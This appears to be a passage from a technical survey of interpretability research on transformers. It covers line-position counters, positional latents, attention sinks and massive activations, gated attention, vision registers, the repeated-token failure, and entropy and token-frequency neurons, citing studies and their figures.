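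The researchers also tried 180 pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs lowered the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply mostly came from code, such as "}}", ">>" and "||". The more the counting heads attended to a pair, the more it tended to disturb the prediction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers correctly predicted from the behaviour of particular heads which input would mislead the model.

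### Replications in open models

All of this concerns one model, which outsiders cannot inspect. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same thing in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. They also trained linear probes for the count at every layer.

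| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe R² | Best layer | Variance in first three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% across sizes | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
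| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Most of the models have a line counter, but size doesn't determine which ones do. The largest GPT-2 model places 19.7 percent of newlines correctly, against 63.8 percent for the smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from the training data, particularly how much formatted text it contained. GPT-2 receives an explicit signal for each token's position in the input, but that is evidently not enough for counting characters in a line.

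The probes for these counters work best in the middle layers of most models, whereas Haiku has a good count after two layers. Three directions usually capture the count, compared with six in Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky calculate from the angle between successive counts that the average activations in Llama and Qwen complete one turn in about 155 steps, close to the line width of 150.

Some of these differences may come from the experimental setup. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. If every line is about 150 characters wide, a token at character 100 always has about 50 left, so a probe can't distinguish a count of characters since the start of the line from an estimate of the characters remaining. In Haiku, the estimate appears later than the count and takes fewer dimensions. The open models differ from Haiku in the same two ways. The probe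 scores are also hard to compare because a linear probe has difficulty reading a curve that returns to its starting point after one line. This might explain how Gemma 3 can score 0.491 and still break lines well. Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions that could settle these questions.

Their results for individual features agree better with the original study. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, they ranked latents by how much average activation varies with position in the line. Many of the top latents are active over a limited range of positions, such as one in Llama that peaks near character 62 and one in Gemma that peaks near 69. In each model, the peaks of the top twenty latents cover almost the whole line.

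Public collections of SAE latents come with labels written by a language model after it reads passages that activate each latent. Sinii and Balagansky compared these labels with the activation curves and found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the latent's role in counting. Passages that activate a line-position latent share no subject matter, so reading them reveals little about what the latent tracks. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty without using automatic labels. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text with known line widths.

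### Brackets, indentation and tables

Gurnee and colleagues also found that Haiku represents the row and column numbers of a table on curves that resemble the line counter's. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested table position, bracket depth, code indentation and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B.

Linear probes identified the table column with at least 98 percent accuracy and the indentation level with about 94 percent. In Qwen, the attention heads that rearrange the indentation levels most strongly also keep them in order, much as Haiku's heads do with character counts. In the Gemma models, the heads rearrange the levels far less, although the probes do equally well.

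The evidence for bracket depth is weaker. Bassi and Tomar count it among the successes because one direction captures over 90 percent of the variance between the average activations for different depths. But a probe for depth was at least 99 percent accurate on its training data and only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new text. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are also nearly identical, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. That looks more like a signal for being inside brackets than a count of depth. Several latents that responded in more than one of the tasks likewise detected the value zero, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as marking the beginning of a structure.

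The size of numbers showed no orderly curve in any of the models. It is the only one of these quantities that concerns a text's content rather than its layout, but one case is too few to conclude much. Bassi and Tomar confirmed that the directions they found carry the information, since exchanging three of them between tokens made the probes' predictions far less accurate than exchanging random ones did. They did not test whether the exchange changes what the model writes.

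### Position from the start of the input

A simpler kind of position is how many tokens have come before. Researchers found it in single neurons well before they looked at lines. Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, were studying neurons that never activate when they noticed some that activate only at the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about. To find others like them, they measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position:

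I(act, pos) = Σ p(a, t) · log [p(a, t) / (p(a) · p(t))]

Here a is either "active" or "inactive", t is a position from 1 to 2,048, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the neuron's activity doesn't depend on position, p(a, t) equals p(a) · p(t), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. A neuron that was active in exactly the first half of every text would score 1 bit. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05 on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code.

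Neurons that track position seem to be a regular product of training. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in the other models. The study includes position neurons whose activity rises and falls like a sine wave as the text goes on.

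Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, connected these waves to the latents of an SAE. They studied GPT-2's activations before the first layer, where each activation is known to be only the sum of two vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. They could therefore give the SAE every combination of token and position and see which of the two each latent responds to.

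The two kinds of latent hardly overlapped. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents, or 0.2 percent, tracked position. Each of the first few positions had one or more latents of its own, while later positions shared latents that cover a range. Before the SAE sets negative values to zero, a position latent's strength is close to a sine wave along the text and rises above zero only once, so a single hump remains afterward. Haiku's character-count features have a similar shape and also rise and fall in a wavelike pattern along a curve.

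Joseph Bloom had trained the SAE on texts of 128 tokens, and it failed badly on longer ones. Latents for early positions became active at late ones, and latents for particular tokens responded to the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also became active on the fragment "leep". The language model processed these positions correctly, so the error lay entirely in the SAE. The problem may be limited to older models. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, while most newer models use rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. Chughtai and Lau report that SAEs for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to fail this way.

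### Sentences and paragraphs

Some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B track the distance from the start of the input, much like the position neurons. Others track the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Sun and colleagues, who identified these latents, believe nobody had described the sentence and paragraph kinds before.

They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far each activation extends along a latent's direction. They then compared these values with the number of tokens since the last period, the last newline and the beginning of the input. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces both sets of numbers with their ranks and, if there are no ties, computes

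ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a token and n is the number of tokens. If a latent's values at five successive tokens after a period are 9, 7, 6, 2 and 1, then ρ is −1, a perfect score, even though the values fall unevenly. In plots of all the dense latents, those beyond the cut-off of 0.4 in either direction stood out as separate groups.

This test can find only latents that mostly rise or mostly fall with distance. A latent that peaks in the middle of a sentence has a correlation near zero and fails, however reliably it tracks position. Most of Haiku's character-count features peak partway along the line, so they would do poorly too. Sinii and Balagansky ranked latents by variance for this reason. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues couldn't explain may therefore also be positional.

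The latents for sentences and paragraphs appear mainly before layer 10 of the model's 26, while those for position in the whole input occur at all depths. One sentence latent in layer 5 is active at the beginnings of sentences, especially topic sentences. If that holds up, the latent responds to a sentence's role in the argument as well as to where it starts. The evidence consists of correlations and examples, and includes no intervention like the one that showed that Haiku uses its character count.

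Sentence and paragraph latents are also hard to separate. Newlines often follow periods, so a latent that correlates with distance from one tends to correlate with distance from the other.

For one paragraph latent, Sun and colleagues also inserted extra newlines in the middle of a paragraph, as a formatting program might. These did not affect the latent, which continued to track the real paragraph. Haiku's character count, by contrast, restarts at every newline. A model with both kinds of feature has to distinguish newlines that only wrap the text from those that end a paragraph. They had found the latent using the distance to the last newline, which was only a proxy for position in the paragraph. The proxy passed their original test because a newline ends a paragraph in most text. The label "tokens since the last newline" would have fitted the correlation but been wrong for any text laid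 out like the Gettysburg example, where a newline comes every few words within a paragraph.

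## Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks, unlike line counts, come from the model's own arithmetic. An attention head gives the current token and every earlier one a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. Because the weights must sum to one, a head cannot give every token zero weight.

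Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and the text has 100 tokens but no apostrophe. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which hold what each token contributes if the head attends to it. If every score is 0, each token gets 1 percent of the weight, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token scores 8 and the others score 0, the first token's weight is 2,981 / 3,080, or about 97 percent, and each of the others gets about 0.03 percent. If the first token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

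*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has much shorter value vectors than other tokens. The paper counts an attention head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, and 91 percent still do when the input is a string of random tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern back to work from 2019 that called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

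A head's output can be split into a part that comes from the sinks and a part that comes from everything else. If C is the set of sink tokens, the output at position k is

outputₖ = Σ (i in C) pᵢvᵢ + Σ (i not in C) pᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the value vector of token i. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, computed both parts for Llama 2 7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." (This is a different team from the one that studied dense latents.) The sinks are "Summer" and the first period. Their part of the output is nearly identical at every position, and it looks much the same for other texts. In effect, the head adds a constant, plus whatever it has found elsewhere in the text.

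### A few enormous numbers

Sink tokens also have a few unusually large activations. Sun and colleagues use "activation" for a single number in the vector, and call it massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, one layer of Llama 2 7B produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. In Llama 2 70B, some activations exceed 15,000.

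The massive numbers always occupy the same few entries of the vector. In Llama 2 7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, and they are massive at the first token and at the first period or newline. Llama 2 13B has massive numbers only at the first token, while Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". The massive numbers appear abruptly, after the second layer in Llama 2 7B, and hardly change until the last few layers.

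Sun and colleagues then set the massive numbers in that layer to zero and let the model continue. It could no longer predict text, and its average score on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting as many ordinary numbers to zero did no damage. When they instead replaced each massive number with its average over 100 texts, the score stayed at 69 percent. So the model depends on these numbers being large, but they don't have to vary with the text.

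If the model needs a constant, giving it one directly should make the massive numbers unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this with three versions of GPT-2. One was standard, one had a special sink token at the start of every text, and one had an extra learned key k′ and value v′ in each head:

softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

Q, K and V hold the query, key and value vectors of the text's tokens. The queries and keys determine the attention scores, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The extra key-value pair works like a token that is always available to the head but isn't part of the text. All three models performed equally well, but only the one with the extra pair had no massive activations. A sink token evidently isn't enough to prevent them. Its keys still have to come from an activation in the residual stream, whereas k′ supplies the key directly.

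This experiment used a small model. Sun and colleagues also suggest that massive activations appear at the first token because every later position can attend to it, and at periods because a period carries little meaning that could be lost. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained dozens of small models, each with about 60 million parameters, and changed one thing at a time. With the standard settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run, and 18 percent of heads ended up with one. Sinks were weaker with a low learning rate, and they disappeared when the researchers used less training text for the same number of steps. Moderate weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights during training, raised the share of heads with sinks to 41 percent.

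The sink can form at a token other than the first. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token. When they put one fixed token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved there. Sinks still formed when they removed all explicit information about position from the model. The first token is still recognisable in that case because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

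To narrow down what a sink must provide, Gu and colleagues also gave each head an extra learned key, like k′ above, but fixed its value vector at zero. 73 percent of heads then used the extra key as their sink and none used the first token, while the models predicted text as well as before. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink at the first token. When they fixed the extra key's value at a long vector instead of zero, the sink moved back to the first token. The heads therefore need a key that can take attention weight while adding only a small constant to their output, and that constant can be zero.

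In the most direct test, Gu and colleagues removed the requirement that a head's attention weights add up to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores. A head that finds no relevant token can then give every token a weight near zero. Sinks and massive activations nearly disappeared. When the researchers kept the sigmoid but rescaled the weights to add up to one, 30 percent of heads had sinks. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unscaled sigmoid reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45 to 2.5 percent and raised prediction error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

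### One layer makes the large values

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the large values to one layer in each trained model it examines. In Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, it is layer 7. Before its feed-forward network, the layer rescales each activation and multiplies every entry by a learned factor. Much of the first token's activation is in entries with large factors, so this step enlarges it more than the activations at other tokens. The feed-forward network then makes it hundreds of times larger. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values remain there.

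Qwen3 has no special start token, so its first token can be any word. But after layer 7, the activation at that position points in almost the same direction for every input. It retains almost no information about the word itself, much as the activation at the end of "northeastern" loses information about its last token, "astern".

Shi and colleagues conclude that sinks result from this uniform activation and are not an artifact of softmax. Sinks become prominent in the layers after the large values appear, which partly supports their view. But they also find a sink in layer 7 itself, which the amplification can't have caused because attention runs before the feed-forward network. They attribute that sink to a uniform direction that was already forming. The sigmoid experiments are harder to reconcile with their view, since changing only how the attention weights are computed removed both sinks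 and massive activations. It seems more likely that softmax creates the need for a sink and that the large values are how the model usually builds one.

Their attempts to weaken sinks show how much a trained model relies on them. From layer 7 on, they deleted part or all of the first token's activation before it entered attention. Deleting the 10% of entries with the largest learned factors raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, while deleting the whole activation lowered it to 37.9. When they fine-tuned the model with the whole activation deleted, it scored 62.2, so the model can unlearn much of this reliance.

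### Why an idle head is useful

Sun and colleagues explain sinks as a way of adding a constant to the attention output. Their zeroing experiment shows that a trained model depends on its massive activations, but it doesn't show why, because zeroing them also destroys the sink and shifts attention to ordinary tokens. Results from Gu's models with a zero value vector suggest that having somewhere to put spare attention matters more than adding a constant.

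On this second view, a sink gives a head a way to do almost nothing. The clearest example is a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the tokens in their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

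Barbero and colleagues also ask why a model would need so many idle heads. Every attention step mixes information between tokens, and a deep model repeats this dozens of times. With too much mixing, the activations at different positions become alike and the model loses track of what was where. The researchers measure mixing by how strongly the final activation at token j depends on the input at token i, and derive an upper limit:

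‖∂vⱼ(final) / ∂vᵢ(input)‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ āᴸ · … · ā²· ā¹

L is the number of layers and C is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum covers every route from i to j through the layers. Each ā is the attention weight at one step of the route, summed over the heads, plus a term for information that stays where it is.

The weights along a route multiply, so a sink reduces the limit more with each added step. In the example with 100 tokens, an ordinary token has a weight of 1 percent without a sink and about 0.03 percent with one. For a single head, two such steps in a row contribute 1 part in 10,000 without the sink and about 1 part in 9.5 million with it.

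Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and recorded how far the change spread. It spread much further after they removed the start marker. However, in small models they had trained with a marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the wider spread may be one symptom of a model that has stopped working properly.

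The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Both predictions have some support. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, and sinks became common as the length grew. They also measured the share of heads in the Llama 3.1 models that put at least 80 percent of their attention weight on the first token. It was 46 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent in the one with 70 billion, and 78 percent in the one with 405 billion.

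Gu and colleagues had also looked at model size, and found more sinks in larger models in only one of five families. Nearly all heads in Llama 3 8B already pass their threshold of 30 percent of the attention weight, so their measure left little room for an increase. The two results may therefore be compatible, but the effect of size is less well established than the effect of text length.

The idle setting and the protection against mixing are compatible explanations, since the first describes what a single head does and the second explains why that helps a deep network. Neither requires a sink, because any other way to switch off a head should also work.

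### Gates that can close

Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities built models with such a switch. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), they multiply the output of each head by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the activation at the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. Each entry of the output has its own gate between 0 and 1. If the gates are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, no matter which tokens it attends to. The researchers trained 15-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens with gates in different places. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

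| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the best evidence for the idle setting. Its gate cannot go below one half, so it cannot switch off a head, and the sink is almost as strong as without any gate. The value gates depend on the token that a head attends to, not on the token doing the attending, so they can't close for one attending token and stay open for the next. They removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink, so sinks can exist without massive activations, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

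Losing the sinks explains only part of why the gated models predict text better. The gate that never falls below one half also improves perplexity, even though it leaves the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the flexibility that a nonlinear step adds to attention.

The gated models also bear on the claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning". On a test of long texts, models with and without gates scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, the length of their training texts. After the models' position encoding was stretched to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 59 at that length and the ungated one scored 32. Sinks are evidently not necessary if a model has gates. But a closed gate also prevents mixing, so the result doesn't count against the idea that deep models need protection from mixing.

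Most transformers that researchers can inspect still have sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, describes them in language models of several designs, in models that also process images, and in pure vision models. It also reports that systematic attempts to remove sinks have become a major line of research since 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the leading commercial models of 2026 still have sinks, because measuring a sink requires access to the attention weights.

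### Do sinks carry content?

If a sink were only a place for spare attention weight, someone inspecting the model could ignore it, and some interpretability tools do leave sink positions out. In a language model, leaving out the first token is mostly safe because that token can attend only to itself, so its activation cannot contain anything about the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same marker, that activation is always the same.

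Sinks later in the text could hold more information. The first period in Llama 2 7B, for example, can attend to the whole sentence before it. But its massive activations hardly vary, and after the rescaling step before attention, its activation vector consists almost entirely of two large entries. The largest massive activation in the model averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and replacing all the massive activations with their averages did not hurt the model's performance. That experiment left the other entries of the sink tokens unchanged, so it doesn't show that those entries carry no information.

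Some researchers give sinks a more active role. Shi and colleagues cite work that interprets them as structural anchors, fixed points for the rest of the model's computation. They also cite work that places the start token's activation in a "dark subspace", made up of directions that have almost no effect on the unembedding's output. An anchor may be useful, but if it is the same for every text, it holds no content from any of them.

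Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token that can attend to every other. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and found that about 2 percent of its patches had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These were mostly patches of plain background that looked like their neighbours. The long vectors appeared only in the larger versions of the model, and only after a third of the training.

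Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches, comparing ordinary patches with those that had unusually long activations. The probes identified a patch's position in the image 42 percent of the time for ordinary patches and 23 percent for the unusual ones. Probes trained to classify the whole image did better with the unusual patches. Their accuracy on aircraft photographs was 17 percent from an ordinary patch and 79 percent from an unusual one, and on cars it was 11 and 85 percent. The model had apparently replaced local information in the unusual patches, such as a piece of empty sky, with information about the whole image.

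The researchers then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Training with even one register made the unusual patches disappear. The cleaner patches also helped with other tasks. For instance, a method that finds objects without labels improved from 35 to 55 percent on one collection of photographs.

Sun and colleagues disagree with Darcet and colleagues about what registers do. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations sit in just one of the four registers, which also receives most of the attention from the token that summarises the image. Sun's team replaced the contents of all four registers, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, so the registers could no longer carry anything about the particular image. Image classification accuracy stayed at 87 percent. Darcet's probes show that information about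 the image is present in the unusual patches, but Sun's test suggests that classification doesn't depend on having it in the registers. The two studies examined different models and different tokens, and the result might differ for a task that depends on finer detail.

Later work suggests that one token may serve as the sink while others store information. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probes individual registers in models that generate images. Probes on the registers whose activations had the largest norms identified the image with only about 2 percent accuracy, while some registers with moderately large norms yielded 90 percent. In *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from sequences of images, registers are designed to carry information about the whole sequence, which other tasks can use.

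A large activation norm or a large share of attention doesn't show whether a token carries content. The best evidence that attention sinks in language models carry almost no content is that their large activation values stay constant and that the first token can attend only to itself.

### What happens when a word repeats

The mechanism that creates a sink has to detect the first token, and this detection can produce errors. Some language models eventually produce unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced this failure to the sink, working mainly with Llama 2.

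They first worked out how the model builds a sink. The first attention layer makes the first token's activation distinguishable from those of all later tokens, and a single neuron can separate the two groups perfectly. In the next layer, a neuron that responds to this difference adds very large values to the first token's activation. This agrees with Sun's observation that massive activations first appear after the second layer of Llama 2 7B.

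What distinguishes the first token is that its attention output contains only its own value vector v. At later positions, the output is normally a mixture. But mixing identical vectors gives the same vector again, whatever the weights. Suppose a prompt has 10 ordinary tokens followed by "the" 500 times, and a head in the first layer spreads its weight evenly. At the last "the", the output is

(500v + u) / 510

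where v is the value vector of "the" and u is the sum of the other ten. About 98 percent of the weight is on v, so the result is nearly the same as for "the" on its own at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks to zero as the repetitions continue. The usual way of encoding position doesn't help, because rotary embeddings change only queries and keys and leave the values alone.

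The later layer then treats the repeated tokens like first tokens. Their activations grow to a similar length, they attract the attention the real sink would have received, and the model's output goes wrong. When Yona and colleagues deleted the neurons responsible, the activations of both the start marker and the repeated tokens became much shorter. A targeted correction based on this analysis stopped the failure without making the model worse at other tasks.

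Gu and colleagues saw a related effect when they filled the whole input with copies of one token. In Llama and Mistral models, no head had a sink at the first token, because all positions had the same activation and shared the attention. In GPT-2 XL, whose learned position vectors keep the copies from being identical, 62 percent of heads still had a sink there.

Yona and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 2 that detects a token whose attention output contains little besides itself. "First token" would be an accurate label for this neuron on almost any ordinary text, and it fails only on inputs as odd as 500 copies of "the".

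## Signals that adjust the model's confidence

A transformer rescales the residual stream once more after its last layer, before the unembedding turns it into scores. This brings every vector to a standard length, so a model can make a prediction less confident by lengthening the vector beforehand.

Take the token "ferry" in the harbourmaster sentence, and suppose that only two continuations are plausible, "into" and "through", with scores that differ by 2. Softmax turns this gap into probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. Now suppose the last layer adds a vector in a direction that affects no token's score, and the sum is twice as long as the original. The rescaling then halves everything that was there before. The gap falls to 1, and the split becomes 73 to 27. "Into" is still the favourite, but by less. In symbols,

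scores = c · W(x + n) / ‖x + n‖ ≈ c · Wx / √(‖x‖² + ‖n‖²)

where W is the unembedding, x is the original vector, n is the addition and c is a constant. The approximation holds if n is perpendicular to x and Wn is close to zero. To double the length, n must be √3, or about 1.7, times as long as x.

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is the usual measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. In the example, it rises from 0.37 to 0.58.

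### Directions with almost no effect on the scores

A few directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no effect on any token's score, although one might expect every direction to matter for some token because the unembedding converts only 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found these directions in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* with a singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. The amplification drops sharply to nearly zero around direction 755, so the last dozen or so directions form a near-null space, where even a long vector hardly changes any score.

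Training conditions affect how pronounced this space is. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The version with dropout amplified the last ten or so directions much less.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last feed-forward network write almost entirely into the near-null space. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found them while comparing GPT-2 models and named them entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights, yet they shift every token's score by nearly the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so weights this large presumably do something useful.

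Stolfo and colleagues tested whether that use depends on the rescaling. They fixed a neuron at its average activity and measured how much the prediction error changed. They then repeated the ablation with the rescaling frozen, so that the model divided by the same number as before the ablation. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through the rescaling is

1 − (effect with rescaling frozen) / (total effect)

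If ablating a neuron normally changes the error by 0.05, but by only 0.01 with the rescaling frozen, then 80 percent of the effect depends on the rescaling. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the rescaling made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons. The share was about 80 percent in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. It was only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so most of the effect in those models comes through some other mechanism.

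*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of rescaling. Ablating any of three entropy neurons worsens predictions in the original GPT-2 Medium but has no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version also has lower average entropy, 2.53 instead of 2.86. The additional training may have caused some of the neurons' loss of influence, because they also became less effective in a control model that kept LayerNorm.

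### When the model hedges

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It slightly raises the prediction error where the model is right, and prevents very large errors where the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model strongly but wrongly expects "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron is active there and reduces the error.

The neuron lowers the model's confidence most clearly in repeated text. When a 100-token passage is immediately repeated, the second copy is easy to predict and the model becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activity during the second copy at its average from the first, and entropy fell by up to another 70 percent. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, the drop was at most 20 percent.

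The neuron depends on induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When the researchers forced the most important of these heads to attend to the first token, as an idle head would, the neuron's average activity fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average during repetition, which contains almost no information about which token comes next, the activity fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond to repetition, whatever the text is.

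Entropy neurons can mislead people who use entropy to detect invented answers. Many systems give a model retrieved documents to answer from, and a good answer often copies from them. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied this in models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. When they ablated the five strongest induction heads, which copy earlier text, correct answers became less likely and entropy rose, so copying makes the model more confident overall. But the same ablation also made the entropy neurons less active. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons barely changed it. The entropy neurons therefore cancel part of the confidence that the model gains from copying a correct answer.

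Kuleshova and colleagues correct for this by multiplying entropy by the share of attention that the induction heads put on a sink. This share is low when the heads are copying. For Llama 2 13B, on questions answered from web pages, the correction raised the score for detecting invented answers from 0.62 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the share of attention on the sink predicts invented answers fairly well by itself, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the problem comes from entropy neurons.

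Entropy neurons don't seem to explain how confidence changes when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot account for the differences in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the comparison covers the neurons' weights and not their activity, and post-training could change how often earlier layers activate them.

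### Falling back on common tokens

A model with little idea of what comes next can still do better than an even spread over the vocabulary, because some tokens are much more common than others. Stolfo and colleagues found that as Pythia 410M becomes less certain, its predictions move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. They also found neurons that control this movement, which they call token-frequency neurons. The relevant direction in the space of scores is

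vᵢ = log pᵢ − average of log p

where pᵢ is the frequency of token i. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "berth". Adding 0.1 · v to the scores then widens the gap between them by 0.1 · log 1,000, or about 0.69, which doubles the odds of "the" relative to "berth".

Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons change the scores directly. Holding the scores constant along v while ablating each neuron removed around 60 percent of the effect for the strongest ones in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

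One neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions towards the token frequencies, because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Someone who saw only that the neuron promotes rare tokens would probably misunderstand its role.

### The link to attention sinks

Attention sinks use the same part of the residual stream. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the "dark" directions in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, meaning the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. The experiments pointed to attention sinks as the use of these directions, although the initial idea was that models might keep long-range information there because it would hardly interfere with the next prediction.

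In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward network in the fourth layer adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the first token. This vector creates the sink, and the last few layers remove it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the second layer writes strongly into the dark directions, and that is also where the massive activations appear. These directions suit a sink because it should affect the next prediction as little as possible.

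Cancedda tested this by filtering activations on 405 English prompts. Predictions stayed poor when a filter removed the dark part of the fourth layer's feed-forward output, even with all other directions intact. Cancedda then exchanged the dark parts of activations between unrelated prompts, position by position. The first token is identical in every prompt, so the exchange left the sink unchanged, and the special importance of the dark directions disappeared. That importance returned when the filter affected only the first token.

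The model's predictions depended less on other directions. Removing 25 percent of all directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones raised the prediction error only from 2.47 to 2.74.

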